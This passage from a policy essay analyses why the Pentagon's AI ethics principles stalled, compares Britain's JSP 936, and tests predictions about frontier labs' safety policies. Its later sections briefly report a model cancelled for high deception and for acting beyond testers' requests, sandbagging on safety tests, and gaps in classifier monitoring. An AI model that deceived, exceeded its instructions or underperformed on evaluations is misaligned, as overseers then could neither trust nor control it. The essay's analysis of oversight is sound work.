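| Independent, but anyone who gets a refusal can try once more at the same odds | 95 percent |
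| The first has a 95 percent chance, and its success raises each of the others to 99 percent | 78 percent |
| Officials settle them in four meetings, each with a 95 percent chance | 81 percent |
| All twenty officials follow one leader, who is 95 percent likely to agree | 95 percent |

Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. So the 36 percent is best read as a warning about long chains, not as a forecast for any real plan.

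The Pathway's completion rate is weak evidence for the model, because almost any rate can be matched by choosing the number of approvals each task needed and the chance of getting each one. The department had finished 55 percent of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort by April 2026. The model predicts about 54 percent if each line needed twelve independent approvals, each with a 95 percent chance of being granted, but it also predicts 53 percent with six approvals at 90 percent. There is no public count of the approvals each task needed.

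The model also applies only when someone asks for approval and someone else might refuse. The AI Ethical Principles mostly stalled without anyone asking. If a program office leaves a warning about unfamiliar pictures out of its requirement, for example, there is no request to refuse.

Part of the record might not count as failed implementation. Van Meter and Van Horn argue in *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) that implementation begins only once a policy has goals and committed funds. The Pathway set goals but left the components to find the money, so implementation arguably never began in the components that didn't find it.

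The evidence supports only the part of this explanation about delay. Repeated requests take time even if they eventually succeed. The CDAO's charter came more than two years after its deadline, and officials blamed this partly on consultation.

### A policy for show

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a less innocent explanation in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organisations need the support of outsiders such as legislators, customers and professional bodies, who expect them to have certain policies and offices. An organisation that adopts these gains legitimacy whether or not they help with its work. If they get in the way, managers can keep them formally in place while staff work as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

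This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupled organisations depend on good faith, with managers assuming that their staff are doing the right thing and avoiding close inspection. They also expected such organisations to count activities instead of results, giving the example of a hospital that counts the patients it treats rather than those it cures.

We would therefore expect the Pentagon to have good documents, little inspection and little data on results, which is a fair description of the record. There is also some evidence of a motive, since the Defense Innovation Board openly gave repairing ties with universities and companies as one reason for having principles. But that motive is compatible with sincerity, because a department that wanted engineers to trust it could reasonably conclude that it had to behave well.

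The Defense Innovation Unit's pilot is harder to explain as merely an effort to look responsible, because its staff read the companies' worksheets and followed up on weak answers. An organisation that cared only about appearances could have accepted the worksheets as they were. But the Unit is a small part of the department, and it chose to do this work itself.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second kind of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), in which people follow a policy but doing so does little to achieve its purpose. A program office might answer every question in the CDAO's toolkit and still field an image tool that gives no warning in snow. Bromley and Powell expected this to become more common as outsiders demand more accountability from organisations whose results are hard to measure.

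The Pathway's tally fits their account well. The CDAO tracked which tasks were complete but had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was working. Outside pressure could make this worse, because when auditors and reporters ask why 29 lines of effort are unfinished, the CDAO has a good reason to finish the easiest ones next.

The department does not publish how many teams ignore the toolkits or how many complete them and change nothing. Both figures would help tell the two kinds of decoupling apart. Teams that ignore the toolkits are not putting the policy into practice, while teams that complete them and change nothing are following the policy without achieving its purpose.

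### Vague aims and conflict

Some policies fail because people disagree about them, others because nobody is sure what they mean. Richard Matland combined the two in a 1995 article, *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*. He sorted policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause, and argued that a different factor decides the outcome in each case:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
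|---|---|---|
| Clear policy | Administrative: resources decide | Political: power decides |
| Vague policy | Experimental: local conditions decide | Symbolic: the strength of local coalitions decides |

The Pentagon's work includes something like all four of Matland's types. Naming Responsible AI leads was clear and uncontroversial, so it only needed people to be available. Hegseth's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" was clear but bitterly disputed, and the department used its power as a customer. Nobody in a program office objects to "governable" software, but teams have to work out what it means, so Matland would expect results to depend on who is on the team. Since January 2026, "responsible AI" has probably been symbolic, because its meaning is both unclear and disputed.

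If the principles are vague but cause little conflict, projects should differ widely rather than all fail in the same way. GAO did find mixed answers in its survey of ten uses of AI, but projects would also differ if some managers had better reasons to care than others.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that help medicine work with a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to an old profession with established norms, have tested ways to turn principles into practice, and can lose their licence or face a lawsuit.

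Mittelstadt's argument only partly fits the Pentagon. Officers share a mission, belong to an old profession and answer to military law, so the department has more of what he considers necessary than most organisations that build AI. But the law of war mainly governs how officers use force, and a program manager who buys an untested image tool faces nothing comparable. Many of the engineers work for suppliers and don't belong to such a profession. Nobody in the department had a tested method for turning "traceable" into a specification.

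### The people who do the work

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) examines workers at the bottom of an organisation, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have wide discretion, too many cases and too little time. They cope by inventing routines, and those routines become the policy the public gets, regardless of what the minister announced.

Program managers have more rules, goals and guidance than they can attend to, and they decide which to take seriously. Lipsky describes a similar problem among officials who deal with the public, which program managers don't. By his reasoning, the department's real policy on the AI Ethical Principles is whatever its program offices habitually write into requirements and contracts.

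Economists reach a similar conclusion from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as the Deputy Secretary, delegates work to an agent, such as a program manager, who knows more about the work and has other interests. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, even if the principal cares about all of them.

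When a program manager spends a month on the image tool's warning, superiors see the delay but not the benefit, because they notice delays long before they notice errors. Hegseth's monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI should strengthen this effect, even if no one tells staff to skip a test.

If incentives are the problem, managers should act when a signature or their own success depends on it, and rarely otherwise. Two cases fit this prediction. After vague contract terms hurt Maven's managers, they improved their contracts. When GAO asked officials about lessons from buying AI, they had not collected any because no policy required it.

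Explaining the stall by missing obligations or weak incentives risks circular reasoning. If a stall means a step that nobody is obliged to take, then missing obligations cause stalls almost by definition. And after any failure, one can say that nobody had enough reason to succeed. The explanation is useful only if behaviour changes when incentives change and other things stay roughly the same.

### No accepted test

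Perhaps program offices would follow the principles if they knew how to check whether a system meets them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the department's slow adoption of many AI tools partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. It proposes organising the evidence about a system around explicit claims. For the Army's hypothetical image tool, one claim might be that it warns analysts about unfamiliar pictures. The program office would collect the test results, records of where the training pictures came from and security reports that bear on this claim, and keep them current while soldiers use the tool.

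This would make the evidence easier to find and to challenge. Somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

If missing tests were the main cause, principles that are easier to measure should advance faster. "Reliable" should be ahead of "equitable", because an engineer can count errors but cannot settle which measure of fairness is right. Extra authority or money should make little difference until researchers develop better tests, and other countries should have the same trouble. The department does not publish its progress by principle, so the first prediction is hard to check.

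A lack of test methods would not explain why a contract left out safeguards that need no new science. The Army can already store each picture an analyst forwards, keep last month's software ready to reinstall, and name an officer who can withdraw the tool.

### Comparisons inside the Pentagon

#### The principles and the weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 is a good comparison because it reproduces all five principles, and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as vague. Weapons testers also have to rely on much the same methods as other testers. So if autonomous weapons teams take the directive more seriously than other teams take the principles, vague wording and missing tests can't fully explain why the principles stall.

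Horowitz reported that many people in the Pentagon avoided autonomous weapons because they feared the review, but there seems to be no similar account of anyone dropping a project for fear of the AI Ethical Principles. The difference is that an autonomous weapon needs six signatures over its two reviews. If each signature had an independent 95 percent chance, the weapon would get through about 74 percent of the time. Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic still applies, but here a refusal stops the weapon and leaves the policy in place.

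But Horowitz's colleagues were partly reacting to a ban that didn't exist, and no public case shows the review making a weapon safer. Senior review could itself be for show. Weapons also get more attention from lawyers and generals than office software does, regardless of which document applies. The comparison therefore supports the view that signatures affect what people do, but it doesn't show whether the resulting AI is better.

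#### Finished and unfinished tasks

The department's central offices finished more of the work they could do alone than of the work that needed many components. Almost every explanation predicts this, because work the offices can do alone needs fewer approvals, produces documents that outsiders can see, is usually clearer, and requires little from the components. Individual tasks are more informative because some of the explanations don't apply to them. The middle columns of the table below are judgements, not official ratings.

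| Task | Many offices must agree | Unclear what to do | Method missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Responsible AI leads | No | No | No | Among the first tasks finished |
| Publish a general toolkit | No | Partly | Partly | Released in November 2023 |
| Write standard contract language | Probably | Partly | Partly | Unfinished in September 2025 |
| Identify the AI workforce | Yes | Yes | No | GAO's recommendations still open in May 2026 |
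| Write a charter for the Working Council | A few | No | No | Not done by October 2026 |

The Working Council's missing charter is the most revealing evidence. Writing one was a specific task that raised no obvious conflict and needed no new test, yet the department went more than five years without a charter. Too few staff might explain the later years, but it seems more likely that the charter went unwritten because no one was required to write it and no one faced consequences when the council stopped meeting.

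The CDAO's charter offers a rough check on this. Hicks signed it only days after the Inspector General's criticism, when outside pressure had grown but the same number of offices had to agree as before. She might have been about to sign anyway, so this one case is only suggestive.

#### Before and after January 2025

The change of administration cannot explain the failures that came before it. Democratic and Republican appointees both left gaps that a fairly short order could have closed.

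The later record does little to show which explanation is right, because the CDAO's staff, its place in the department and the leaders' aims all changed within about a year. Only Matland's explanation easily accounts for a change of aims. On his account, the strategy turned Responsible AI from a vague policy that few people opposed into one that the department's own leaders disputed, and they had the power to settle the dispute.

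Many of the same offices now face deadlines for deploying AI under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. If they meet most of them, that would be evidence that long approval chains are less of an obstacle when leaders keep asking. The evidence would be imperfect, because Hegseth also created a board to waive some of the approvals.

### Britain's compulsory policy

If the Pentagon had made its principles compulsory for all AI and not only for weapons, its policy would have resembled Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published in November 2024. MOD had adopted five ethical principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the public first part of JSP 936, turns them into instructions for every defence project that includes AI, from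 weapons to office software.

The British policy uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. Each of the ministry's organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement on its AI ethics with evidence that auditors can check. Particularly novel, risky or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or a minister. Outside weapons, the American principles lack compulsory duties, a named senior person in each organisation and a regular report.

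JSP 936 also gives teams a lot of room to delay compliance. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance". This is honest and probably sensible, since people soon lose respect for a rule that nobody can follow. But the cover note sets no general deadline, so a team can go on planning for a long time.

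#### What the first year produced

The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the senior officers' first statements, eleven months after the policy came out. Seventeen organisations had named a senior officer, including the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had built the policy into their existing checks. The ministry described its overall progress as "at a formative stage".

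The gaps were familiar ones, and all the statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and the policy had not yet been fully turned into guidance for particular uses. The ministry had anticipated the cost. The minutes of a May 2024 meeting of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which discussed early work by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, record that "Responsible AI is not free" (MOD, 2024).

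The ministry gives no figure for how many AI systems met the requirements, missed them or changed because of them. It concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it bases this on the organisations' own statements. The senior officers are not responsible for checking individual systems, so an organisation could submit a good statement while using a bad image tool. That would be an example of the gap Meyer and Rowan described between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work.

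Outside accounts point to the same weak spots. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* suggests that the ministry has yet to turn this duty into concrete contract terms. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a 2026 review of the text of JSP 936 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including what counts as adequate evidence and how people work with AI. The review covered the requirements, not how well projects complied with them. Outsiders also can't easily check the detailed guidance, since the policy's ethical risk assessment toolkit is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of teaching cards on military AI ethics.

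#### What Britain adds

Making the policy compulsory in Britain seems to have produced appointments and reports quickly, but it did not produce skilled staff, contract clauses or test methods in the first year, and there was no reason to expect it would. Britain lacked tests and experts too, without a reversal like Hegseth's, which supports the view that these shortages are real obstacles.

The British case is weaker evidence about incentives. The ministry made appointments and reporting compulsory, and both happened. The duties on individual projects are also compulsory on paper, but the first report doesn't show whether anyone lost money, time or an approval for missing them. Eleven months is also a very short time to judge by. The Pathway's early record included many appointments too, so Britain could be at the start of a success or of a similar stall.

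NATO's principles add less evidence, because its members buy most of the alliance's weapons and software, and the principles have to pass through each country's ministry before they reach a program office. The alliance adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They are close to the Pentagon's, and the one on responsibility repeats the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares NATO's use of the phrase with American and British wording.

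The Cove's article argues that Australian commanders who deploy with allies in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into the shared targeting tool. If so, an American or British requirement can matter more to an Australian officer than any of the published principles.

### What the comparisons leave standing

Incentives explain the most evidence. They explain why simple tasks went undone, why Maven's managers fixed contracts that were hurting them, and why officials worried more about Directive 3000.09 than about the principles. They do not explain everything, because even a manager with every reason to make promotion software "equitable" would not know which measure of fairness to choose.

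Vague aims and missing tests overlap heavily, and asking which came first is often pointless. Nobody can test for a property until someone has defined it, and people tend to leave a property undefined if they don't know how to test it. The promotion software is an exception, because engineers already have the measures and lack only the decision. For most requirements, the department would have to deal with both problems together.

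The simple version of the "too many approvals" explanation fits the evidence worst. It can't explain why the Working Council had no charter, and it treats silent omissions as refusals. Approvals do slow things down, especially for tasks that many components share. Scarce resources also deserve more weight than they get in most of these theories. Matland's administrative cases depend on resources, and three people in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division or a British officer without expert staff can't do very much, even with clear policy and strong incentives.

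The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the policy was for show or was sincere but backed by weak incentives, because both would produce good documents, little inspection and unchanged contracts. Outsiders rarely see what would distinguish them, which is what leaders wanted and what they did when they learned that projects were ignoring the principles. Sincerity may also have varied by person. Hicks could have been sincere while some components named a Responsible AI lead only to satisfy her office.

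The ready-made clauses in the unfinished acquisition toolkit would spare contracting officers much of the vagueness and technical difficulty. If the department publishes the toolkit without requiring its use and program offices start using the clauses, they mainly lacked the means. If they ignore the clauses until a superior refuses to sign a contract without them, the problem was mostly incentives. If the clauses appear in every contract but the Army never uses its right to retest the software after an update, Bromley and Powell's explanation applies to the Pentagon.

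## What does the Pentagon's record predict for frontier labs' safety policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies look stronger than the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles because somebody has to approve a dangerous model before release. But the approvers work for the company that wants to release the model, and the company can rewrite its policy within weeks. If the Pentagon's principles stalled mainly because incentives were weak, we should expect labs to keep the promises that a release depends on, fall behind on the others, and change the text when a promise becomes too hard to keep.

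### How the policies work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

A policy starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a catastrophe much more likely if a model had them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

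All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. One way to cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for AI that makes progress "substantially" faster than in the past, but gives no number.

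Suppose OpenAI builds a model that might help a novice make a known pathogen. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. If the group decides the model has reached the High capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This report lists each way the model could cause severe harm, a safeguard against it, such as monitoring users, and evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

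OpenAI needs safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. In the 2025 framework, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. It also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

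Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to warn staff before a model crosses a critical level. If a model does cross one, staff write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees, but the framework doesn't identify that function. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the update overall in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but calls its governance section thin.

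Anthropic's policy used to resemble the other two. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The original version required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

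Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must explain in it why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and any resulting release plans. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

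Anthropic also sets public goals, which it grades its own progress on but does not treat as hard commitments. One was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. Unlike most of the Pathway's tasks, this goal specified a measurable result.

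The companies can amend their policies quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. Five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a shorter period than the Pentagon normally needs to issue one new directive. The July version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 and promises to review it at least once a year.

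### How they compare with the Pentagon's rules

| | AI Ethical Principles outside weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Frontier safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Secretary's memorandum | Standing order | Voluntary, but some laws now require similar documents |
| Named decision-maker | None for each system | Three officials at each stage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, "leadership" at OpenAI, unnamed at Google DeepMind |
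| Gate before deployment | None | Before development and before fielding, for certain weapons | Safeguards must be adequate at OpenAI and Google DeepMind once a model crosses a threshold; at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions |
| Staff | Three of the CDAO's ten Responsible AI posts filled | A working group from several offices | No minimum number |
| Outside audit | GAO and the Inspector General | The same, plus reports to Congress | Yearly procedural review at Anthropic; outside testing at the company's discretion at the other two |
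| Ease of amendment | A signature | About 160 working days | The company's own decision |

Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is the closest match to the labs' safety policies because it also has thresholds, a review and people who can refuse. But its reviewers don't run the program developing the weapon, whereas a lab's chief executive has to both protect the public from a model and earn money from it. The labs' policies are also as easy to amend as the Pentagon's memorandums, which were the easiest of its binding rules to reverse.

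### The laws behind the policies

Governments have started to require safety frameworks like these. GovAI describes the companies' policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's audits.

| Law | What large developers must do | From when |
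|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar duties and undergo a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
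| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework and report on their models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Signing the EU's voluntary code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is legally binding. The Act applies these duties to the most capable general-purpose models.

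SB 53 requires frontier labs to publish a safety framework, and California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own. But the lab decides most of what it promises in the framework, and it can make a material change as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A lab's better-known safety policy may also not be the document with legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the laws' computing-power thresholds. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the framework that California enforces.

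### Six predictions

The Pentagon is only one organisation, and the labs already have a record going back to 2023, so these predictions test whether the explanation for the Pentagon's stall also fits the labs. Each has a stated result that would count against it.

1. *Documents and appointments will come before measurement and monitoring.* The CDAO could write a toolkit alone, but monitoring needs money and continued work from many teams. Labs face a similar cost. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The prediction fails if at least two of the three companies monitored most internal use of their models, and published how often the monitoring missed bad behaviour, within a year of their first policy.

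2. *Companies will keep promises tied to a release more often than other promises.* If a report is missing before a launch, the person who has to approve the launch will probably notice. Nobody has to sign anything when a company neglects research on a new type of risk. To test this, outsiders could list every checkable promise in the three policies and compare how many of each kind the companies kept on time. The prediction fails if companies did no better on the promises tied to a release.

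3. *Under pressure, companies will rewrite a policy more often than they openly break it.* Hegseth left the principles in place and redefined Responsible AI, which took only a signature. A lab can amend its policy almost as easily, and SB 53 gives it another reason to do so, because a breach can bring a fine while an amendment needs only an explanation. The relevant cases are those where a promise would delay a release or a training run. The prediction fails if open breaches outnumber amendments that loosen the promise, or if companies usually accept the delay and leave the text alone.

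4. *Companies will put fewer models in the strictest category than independent experts would.* The organisation that wants an autonomous weapon decides first whether it needs senior review, and by 2019 no weapon had needed it. Labs also classify their own models, and the strictest category brings the most expensive duties. A low count proves little by itself, because these categories are meant for rare cases. OpenAI first placed a model in its Critical category in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The prediction fails if outside evaluators with similar access usually agree with the companies' classifications or find them too strict.

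5. *Safety teams will lose people or influence before the policy's text gets weaker.* The CDAO had seven empty Responsible AI posts and lost its direct line to the Deputy Secretary while the Pathway formally stayed in force. Labs can also cut a team without amending anything. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The prediction fails if companies that weaken their policies had usually kept their safety teams' size and reporting lines intact until then.

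6. *Laws will produce documents and reports well before they change a release.* Britain's compulsory policy quickly produced appointments and yearly statements, but there was no public evidence that it had changed a system. The state laws also mostly require documents and reports, which officials can check more easily than whether a model is safe. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2028, a regulator or an audit under one of these laws has publicly caused a company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

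### Where the comparison is weak

Labs are much smaller than the Pentagon and release far fewer systems. Unlike the Responsible AI Division, a lab's safety team can test every major model, and its members may work in the same building as the engineers. These differences weaken the prediction that measurement will lag behind documents, and they give insiders a better chance of spotting a broken promise. Anthropic, for instance, shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously.

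A lab writes the policy and builds the model itself, which is another reason to expect labs to do better than the Pentagon on measurement. OpenAI, for example, can tell its own engineers to add a safeguard and can inspect its own training data, without depending on a contract or a secretive supplier.

But the gate is weaker when everything is in one company, because a lab's leaders approve a model that the company needs to sell. They could complete every report on time and still accept too much risk. Labs could then keep the promises tied to a release, as predicted, without making the models much safer.

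Labs have many more AI experts than the average program office, so they should be able to design better tests. This weakens the prediction about measurement less than one might expect, because some of the tests they need don't exist yet. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, as an area that needs more research. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the company's thresholds.

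Commercial pressure probably affects labs more than it affects the Pentagon. A lab that delays a model may lose revenue and staff to a rival, whereas the Army doesn't lose customers if it fields its image tool three months late. This added pressure makes the predictions about safety teams and the strictest category more likely to hold.

The effect on rewriting is less clear, because all three policies already allow for competition. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. A company with such exceptions may not need to amend its policy under pressure, which weakens the prediction about rewriting. Labs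 also don't always yield to competition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

Labs also lack a standing auditor like GAO. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it made good decisions. Its policy requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if either the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or the Trust asks for a review. Without a standing auditor, the six predictions are harder to check, especially the ones about staffing and classification, though no less likely to be true. Illinois's audits could help from 2028, if the auditors can publish enough of what they find.

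## Do the frontier labs' records bear out the predictions?

By early December 2026, the labs' records supported two of the six predictions, one about monitoring and one about rewriting policies. The other four can't be tested yet, and nothing has clearly contradicted any of them.

Even the two successes are limited evidence for the predictions, which were made after much of this record was public. For example, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and this helped suggest the prediction about rewriting, so the match is partly built in. Correctly predicting later events would be much stronger evidence.

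| Prediction | Mark | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and appointments come before measurement and monitoring | Supported | Almost any theory of organisations predicts this |
| Companies keep promises tied to a release more often than others | Untestable so far | Nobody has listed and checked all the promises |
| Companies rewrite a policy more often than they openly break it | Supported, narrowly | They have also accepted several delays |
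| Companies use the strictest category less than outside experts would | Untestable so far | Few outsiders have had enough access to judge |
| Safety teams lose people or influence before the text gets weaker | Untestable so far | Companies don't publish the size of these teams |
| Laws produce documents well before they change a release | Untestable so far | The test runs until the end of 2028 |

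### Monitoring came late

The companies had a year from their first policies to disprove the prediction about monitoring by publishing how often their monitoring missed bad behaviour. None had done so when that year ended, in September 2024 for Anthropic, December 2024 for OpenAI and May 2025 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, almost three years after the company's first policy, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use and evaluates that monitoring.

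Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The same report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had missed the gap earlier and went back to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap reflects poorly on Anthropic's monitoring, but its disclosure is encouraging. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about its own AI.

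### Promises that a release depends on

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do without asking for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is where both faults would do the most damage.

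The cancellation hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a problem that its 2025 framework might not have caught, since a deceptive model could stay below all of the framework's capability thresholds. So OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than the one it had published. This reflects well on the people who made the decision, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would do the same next time.

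Some OpenAI models had been delayed earlier. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety and Security Committee of its board that can hold back a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, notes that Kolter reported no pushback but that details of when and why are lacking. Even so, Kolter's count of formal requests is more than the Pentagon has disclosed since 2019 about its senior review of autonomous weapons.

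Companies have a worse record on safety reports, although these too are tied to a release. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new public model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety summary, about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on the company's own classification of its product, and neither company delayed its launch until a report was ready.

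The clearest failure involved a promise of computing power rather than a release. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

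These cases don't form a pattern. The superalignment promise and the cancelled model fit the prediction, but the late reports count against it. So does Anthropic's record. The company was early in meeting its public goal on testing weapons safeguards and has published its Risk Reports on schedule, in February and August, though no single launch depended on either.

### Attempts to score the promises

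A fair test needs a full list of promises, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

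Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclose, and a company may guard its weights well while saying little about how. The zero is therefore equally consistent with ordinary secrecy and with the idea that companies neglect promises that no launch depends on.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies using public evidence and questionnaire responses. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The grades combine what companies do with what the panel thinks of their strategy, so they don't measure what share of its promises each company kept.

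The questionnaire is more useful for tracking change. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One company answered more than three weeks, and another more than two weeks. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give considerably more access.

### Rewriting instead of breaking

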